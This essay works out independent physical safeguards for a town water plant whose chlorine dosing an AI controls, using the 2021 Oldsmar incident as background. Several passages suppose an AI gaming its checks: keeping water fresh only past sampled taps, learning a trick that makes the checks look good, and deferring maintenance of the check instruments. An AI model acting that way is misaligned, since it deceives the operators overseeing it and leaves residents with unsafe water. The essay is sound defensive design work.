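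Regular practice would preserve much of the skill at a modest cost. Suppose five crews share the work at Yokkaichi and each runs the column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month. Each crew makes about 32 adjustments in that shift. If manual control uses 100 units of steam per shift and the AI 60, a month of 90 shifts takes 5,400 units with the AI alone and

85 × 60 + 5 × 100 = 5,600

with the practice shifts, an increase of about 4 per cent. The crews could use the same shifts to read the local gauges against the display, as they would have to in a real failure. A simulator would save the steam, but it cannot show that the gauges and hand valves in the plant still work.

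## A worked design: independent measurement for a water plant run by AI

A town's water plant is a good example for working out which independent instruments an AI-run process needs, because it has few hazards and the calculations are short. One such plant, in Oldsmar, Florida, was the site of a well-known scare in 2021.

### What happened at Oldsmar

On Friday 5 February 2021, an operator saw his cursor move by itself and the dose of sodium hydroxide (lye) rise from about 100 parts per million (ppm) to 11,100. Lye controls the water's acidity and is the main ingredient of liquid drain cleaner, according to KPBS's *FBI Called In After Hacker Tries To Poison Tampa-Area City's Water* (2021). The operator put the dose back at once.

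The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021) records two remote logins that day. The first, at 8 a.m., was brief, and staff ignored it because supervisors often looked at the system remotely. The second, at 1.30 p.m., lasted three to five minutes and included the dose change.

There were two further checks downstream. Al Braithwaite, then the city manager, told reporters that a change in dose would have set off pH alarms throughout the system. The sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, said the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply, according to FOX 13 News' *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago*. None of the published accounts makes clear whether the pH alarms had their own wiring. If they reached staff only through the plant's control software, anyone who could change the dose might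 also have been able to silence them. The delay did not depend on any alarm, but it would have helped only if somebody noticed the problem within a day.

Two years later it became doubtful that anyone had broken in. In March 2023 Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) reported that Braithwaite now called it a "non-event" in which an employee had clicked the wrong buttons and the problem was resolved in two minutes. He said the FBI had found no sign of outside access. Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) reported that the FBI's Tampa office said only that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion, and did not explain when its investigation had ended or why it had published nothing. The sheriff's office said its own case was still open.

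CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* recalls that the water industry's information-sharing centre suggested an innocent explanation early on. An authorised user might have meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 and failed to delete the old zeros. Typing 111 in front of the two leftover zeros gives 11100, the figure the sheriff announced.

A physical limit on the dose works against a burglar and a typing error alike. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) gives the plant's capacity as 2 million gallons a day, or about 315 cubic metres an hour. If the 11,100 ppm meant the dose in the water, the plant at full flow would have needed

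315 m³/h × 11.1 kg/m³ = 3,500 kg of lye an hour,

compared with about 32 kg in normal operation. A pump that could deliver only twice the normal dose would have stopped at 200 ppm, which is still a serious overdose but a far smaller one. The accounts do not give the size of Oldsmar's pump. Six days after the event, CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021), a joint advisory with the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), recommended limits of this kind, including the size of the chemical pump and of the chemical tank, the gearing on valves, and pressure switches.

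Oldsmar's first line of defence was a person who noticed a setting move. At a plant where software adjusts the dose every five minutes, a moving setting is normal and would not raise suspicion.

### Sizing the pump

Suppose a town of about 10,000 people has a plant where an AI sets the dose of chlorine, which kills germs in the water. The plant treats 167 cubic metres an hour for 16 hours by day and 80 an hour for 8 hours at night, or about 3,300 a day. The numbers in this design are illustrative, and a real plant would need its own.

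The chlorine comes as sodium hypochlorite, a strong bleach, with 120 grams of chlorine per litre. The dose in milligrams per litre (mg/L), which for water is the same as ppm, is

dose = pump rate (L/h) × strength (g/L) / water flow (m³/h).

The federal limit for chlorine in drinking water is 4.0 mg/L, in the text of the rule on FindLaw. Utilities comply with it as a yearly average, so one bad hour does not break the law, but it makes a sensible ceiling. If the pump can physically deliver no more than 5 litres an hour, the highest daytime dose is

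5 × 120 / 167 = 3.6 mg/L.

By day, when 120 cubic metres of water flow through the plant each hour, no command from the AI or an intruder can raise the chlorine dose above 5 mg/L. At night the flow falls to 80 cubic metres an hour, and the same pump at full speed gives 5 × 120 / 80 = 7.5 mg/L. If the water stops while the pump keeps running, an hour's chlorine (600 grams) collects in the standing water near the injection point. In 2 cubic metres of water, that is 300 mg/L.

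The pump therefore needs a link to the flow that does not pass through software. A mechanical flow meter, in which the water turns a small rotor, can close an electrical contact every 100 litres, and each closure can trigger one stroke of the pump. If the pump's head holds 3 millilitres, the dose cannot exceed 3.6 mg/L at any flow, and the pump stops when the water stops. The AI controls only the length of the stroke, from zero to full. For a normal dose of 1.5 mg/L, it would use 42 per cent of the full stroke. If the contact chatters and sends extra pulses, the pump's top speed still limits the rate to 5 litres an hour.

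A small pump also suits the low feed rate this plant needs at night. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), a design guide from ten US states and Ontario, requires pumps to run at no less than 20 per cent of their range, or 10 per cent if pulse rate and stroke length adjust independently, as they do here. The plant needs 1 litre an hour at night, which is 20 per cent of a 5-litre pump's range but only 5 per cent of a 20-litre pump's, below either minimum. The Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards* page lists a 2022 edition as current, so a designer should check each rule against that edition.

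The limit also depends on what surrounds the pump. Bleach can siphon through a stopped pump, so the 2012 standards require a device to prevent this. They also limit the day tank, the small tank that feeds the pump, to 30 hours' supply. This plant uses about 41 litres a day, so a 50-litre tank would be enough. If a full tank drained into a full reservoir of 1,650 cubic metres, which is 12 hours' supply for the town, the chlorine would rise by 3.6 mg/L. If the pump drew directly on a month's stock, the same accident would add about 90 mg/L. The standards forbid automatic filling of day tanks unless a regulator agrees, so the AI could not refill the tank.

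### Five checks and what each one covers

A cap on the pump does not prevent underdosing, which is more likely than overdosing to make people ill at this plant. A state rule in the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *SDRR by state* requires at least 0.2 mg/L of free chlorine throughout the town's pipes. Suppose the water uses up 0.5 mg/L of the dose in the plant, leaving 1.0 mg/L at the outlet. The AI's own sensor measures this value. A second chlorine sensor, on a separate tap, opens a relay if its reading stays above 2.5 mg/L or below 0.5 mg/L for ten minutes.

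The relay should cut power to both the chlorine pump and the well pumps, leaving the town to draw on the reservoir. If it stopped only the chlorine pump, a false alarm for too much chlorine would send untreated water to the town. In ten minutes only 28 cubic metres of badly dosed water can get past the sensor, less than 2 per cent of a full reservoir. For unattended plants that treat river or lake water, the 2012 standards require automatic shutdown on every major alarm, forbid automatic restart afterwards, and call for enough stored water to cover the gap. A plant on wells could adopt the same rules.

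The table applies the four tests of independence given earlier.

| Check | Hazard | Tests passed | Who reads it, how often | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pump driven by the meter's contact | Overdose, or dosing into standing water | All, except that the AI sets the stroke | Operator times the pump on a measuring tube weekly | More than 84 mL in a minute at full stroke: shut down and inspect the pump |
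| Second chlorine sensor with relay | Too much or too little chlorine | All four | Relay, continuously; operator, daily | Relay stops the dosing and well pumps; a person restarts them |
| Hand-tested samples | Drift in either sensor, low chlorine in town | All four | Operator, daily at the plant and at one address in town | Above 0.3 mg/L at the plant: repeat with fresh reagent, then set the dose by hand |
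| Float switch in the day tank | Empty tank, or one draining too fast | All four | Rings a bell and phones the standby operator | Operator checks the day's use before refilling |
| Mechanical flow meter | False flow reading | All four against the AI's electronic meter | Operator, daily | Above 5 per cent: fixed dose by hand until a technician finds the faulty meter |

The float switch sits at the 5-litre mark. On an ordinary day the operator refills the tank with about 9 litres left, so the bell means that the pump has dosed too much or that the town has used more water than usual. If the pump's stroke stuck at full, a tank filled at 8 a.m. would ring the bell at about 5 p.m. The weekly test should trip the switch by lowering the liquid, because testers at Texas City moved the float by hand and missed a fault.

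The hand test uses a reagent that turns pink in proportion to the chlorine, so it works on a different principle from the sensor's electrodes. However, chlorine far above the kit's range can bleach the dye, so a gross overdose may look like no chlorine. An operator who sees a clear sample should dilute it and test again before raising the dose.

The tank and the flow meter together give a third estimate of the dose, because the 2012 standards ask for a way to calculate independently how much chemical the plant feeds each day. The operator reads the fall in the tank against marks on its side. A fall of 41.4 litres over 3,312 cubic metres of water gives

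41.4 × 120 / 3,312 = 1.5 mg/L.

This is a daily residual test done by hand. It can miss a fault in the meter because the same meter drives the pump. If the meter's rotor drags and it counts only half the water, the pump makes half as many strokes, so the calculation still gives 1.5 when the true dose is 0.75. Either the daily comparison with the AI's electronic meter or the second chlorine sensor would catch this.

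Much of this equipment is already common. The rules for unattended plants in Justia's *Wisconsin Administrative Code* include alarms for a chemical feed outside its range, daily visits by an operator, manual override and, where appropriate, continuous measurement of chlorine. The design adds wiring that puts some of these checks beyond the AI's control.

### Should the AI see the check readings?

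The second sensor is a better check on the AI if the AI does not receive its readings. As the chiller example showed, a reading that enters the AI's score stops being a check on it. Even as a plain input, the reading would let the software, or an intruder who has taken it over, tell when a wrong dose would go unnoticed. Engineers will be tempted to share the readings anyway, because the AI could then notice when its own sensor had drifted, and it would dose more accurately on most days.

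Hiding the independent readings from the AI does little harm here. If the AI's sensor drifts until it reads 0.35 mg/L too high, the AI holds the true level at 0.65 mg/L instead of 1.0. The relay stays closed, and the next morning the operator notices that the sensor disagrees with the hand sample and has it recalibrated. The AI gets a corrected sensor without seeing the check, and the chlorine is slightly weak for at most a day. In a process where a small error did harm within minutes, hiding the readings would be more harmful, and the design would have to rely more on a relay.

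The AI needs a signal when the relay trips and cuts the pumps. Otherwise it will respond to the falling chlorine by lengthening the pump stroke, and the first water after the restart will get too much. A spare contact on the relay can send the AI a single on-off signal so that it holds its last setting. After many trips, software that keeps learning can use this signal to work out roughly where the limits are. That is harmless if it avoids trips by dosing properly, and the other checks are there in case it doesn't.

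People can also pass readings to the AI. If an operator types the hand samples into the maintenance system, any program that reads that system can see them, so they belong in a paper logbook or on a computer that has no part in control. Staff can also leak readings by using them to choose between versions of the software. Suppose one version in ten has learned a trick that makes the checks look good, and the utility tries ten versions and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. The chance that at least one of the ten has the trick is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, and the utility would tend to keep that version. A utility that selects software this way needs a check that played no part in the selection, such as a month of samples by an outside laboratory.

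### When the AI also plans the work

Software that controls dosing may also end up planning calibration, repairs and orders, since the data are already there. Each of these jobs gives it influence over the instruments that check it, and the checks can decay without any bad intent. If the AI's score doesn't include the check readings, spending money on the check instruments never improves that score, so a program told to cut costs will put off their maintenance.

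Suppose the second chlorine sensor develops a hidden fault once every two years on average. With a thorough test every month, it is dead about 2 per cent of the time, by the proof-test arithmetic used for level switches. If the program extends the interval to a year, the figure rises to 21 per cent, with no visible change on the display.

Calibration can also undo the instruments' independence. A technician who adjusts the AI's sensor and the second sensor with the same bottle of reagent will introduce the same error into both if the reagent has expired. Hand samples tested with that reagent would repeat the error. Using two test kits with reagent from different batches, and comparing both with a sealed colour standard, would reveal the error.

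Purchasing has the most direct effect, because the pump's cap assumes a particular bleach and a particular pump. The strongest bleach that keeps the daytime maximum at 4 mg/L is

4 × 167 / 5 = 134 g/L.

A bleach delivery at 150 g/L would raise the maximum to 4.5. A replacement pump with a head twice as large would raise it to 7.2, though it might look like a sensible upgrade on an order form. Bleach also weakens in storage, and the 2012 standards advise adjusting the feed rate as it does. If the strength falls to 100 g/L, the operator's daily calculation will overstate the dose by a fifth unless somebody measures the strength again. Chemicals can also be put in the wrong storage tank, which EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, lists among the troubles of cooling-water systems at nuclear plants.

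The operator can test a delivery with the same kit by mixing one millilitre of bleach into a litre of chlorine-free water, then mixing 10 millilitres of that solution into another litre of chlorine-free water. The second solution should read 1.2 mg/L. A reading above 1.3 mg/L means the delivery is too strong. The operator should log the result before the driver connects the hose.

The AI can still draft the schedule and the orders, but a person should decide on the check instruments and their test dates, the trip settings, the reagents, the bleach and the pump. With monthly calibrations and deliveries and a few spare parts, that comes to about 30 decisions a year. A supervisor can consider that many properly, but not hundreds of dose changes a day.

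### Objections to the design

The plant can manage **false trips**, which air bubbles and dirt on a chlorine sensor might cause four times a year. Each time, the standby operator drives in, tests the water by hand and restarts the pumps while the town uses stored water. If that proves too often, the plant could use three sensors and trip only when two agree, which would cut false trips to less than once a year but triple the calibration work. The bigger danger is that tired staff will wire around the relay, so it needs a bypass switch that sounds a buzzer while it is on and works only with a key held by a supervisor.

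The plant sometimes has good reason to exceed its own limits. US rules let a utility raise chlorine for as long as necessary after events such as a burst main (EPA, 2015). The cap leaves room for more than twice the normal dose. Beyond that, staff would have to add chlorine by hand and test as they go, which is slower but leaves the decision to a person.

**Staff workload** is harder for a small utility to manage. Each day, the readings and the plant sample take perhaps 15 minutes and the sample in town another 30. Weekly tests of the relay, the float and the pump might take 40 minutes, and the monthly calibration and delivery test an hour and a half. That comes to about 330 hours a year, or 8 per cent of two employees' working time. Sampling in town twice a week instead of daily would save 130 of those hours.

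Some of this work prepares staff to run the plant when its computers fail. When ransomware hit a computer at a Maine wastewater plant in July 2021, staff ran the treatment by local control and made more frequent rounds, according to CISA's *Ongoing Cyber Threats to U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2021). No schedule can guarantee that a bored operator tests the water instead of copying yesterday's figure, but a supervisor can occasionally hand over a doctored sample and check whether the log reflects it.

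Errors too small for the instruments to show matter little if the design has enough margin. Suppose a fault, or a habit the AI has learned, keeps the chlorine 0.1 mg/L below what its sensor reports. The plant would save about 1,000 litres of bleach a year, and a single hand test, uncertain by 0.1 mg/L, could not show the shift. The average of 25 daily comparisons between the hand test and the sensor is uncertain by only 0.02 mg/L, so the shift would appear within a month if somebody plots the differences. A constant error in the test kit would hide it permanently, but water at 0.9 mg/L instead of 1.0 is still safe, because the relay acts at 0.5.

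The margin is less reassuring for harm that builds up slowly. Chlorine reacts with natural matter in the water to form by-products, which regulators limit because of their long-term health risks. A dose kept slightly too high for years would produce more of these by-products, so the utility would have to measure them directly.

**Water that is good only where somebody samples it** requires a different method. Chlorine fades in the pipes. If it loses 5 per cent an hour, water that leaves the plant at 1.0 mg/L will have only about 0.09 mg/L when it reaches the end of a quiet street two days later, below the minimum of 0.2. If the AI also runs the valves and pumps in the town's network, and its score includes the chlorine at six fixed taps, it could learn to keep fresh water moving past those taps and let the water in other streets go stagnant.

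Sampling at randomly chosen addresses removes the advantage. If a tenth of the town has weak chlorine, 30 random samples miss it only 4 times in 100. If the problem affects one address in a hundred, 30 samples miss it 74 times in 100, and it takes about 300 samples to reduce that to 5 in 100. Random sampling therefore finds widespread neglect within a month and a single bad street perhaps within a year. Somebody other than the AI must choose the addresses, and the list should be kept out of any system the AI can read.

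This design does not protect against **hazards that nobody foresaw**. All five checks measure chlorine, bleach or water flow. If sewage seeped into a main, the sensors might show a drop in chlorine, but if the pipes began to release lead, none of the checks would detect it. An engineer could add a lead test, but the instruments could still miss other hazards that nobody has thought of.

Two measures reduce the exposure. The first is to limit what the AI can change. An AI that sets only the stroke of a chlorine pump can cause few surprises, but one that also controls acidity could make the water corrosive while every chlorine reading stayed normal. The second is to keep open channels that can reveal many kinds of hazard, such as calls from residents, who can notice a strange taste, a smell or a rash without knowing the cause. A person at the utility should take these calls before any software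 sorts or summarises them. The calls would not reveal lead, which has no taste.
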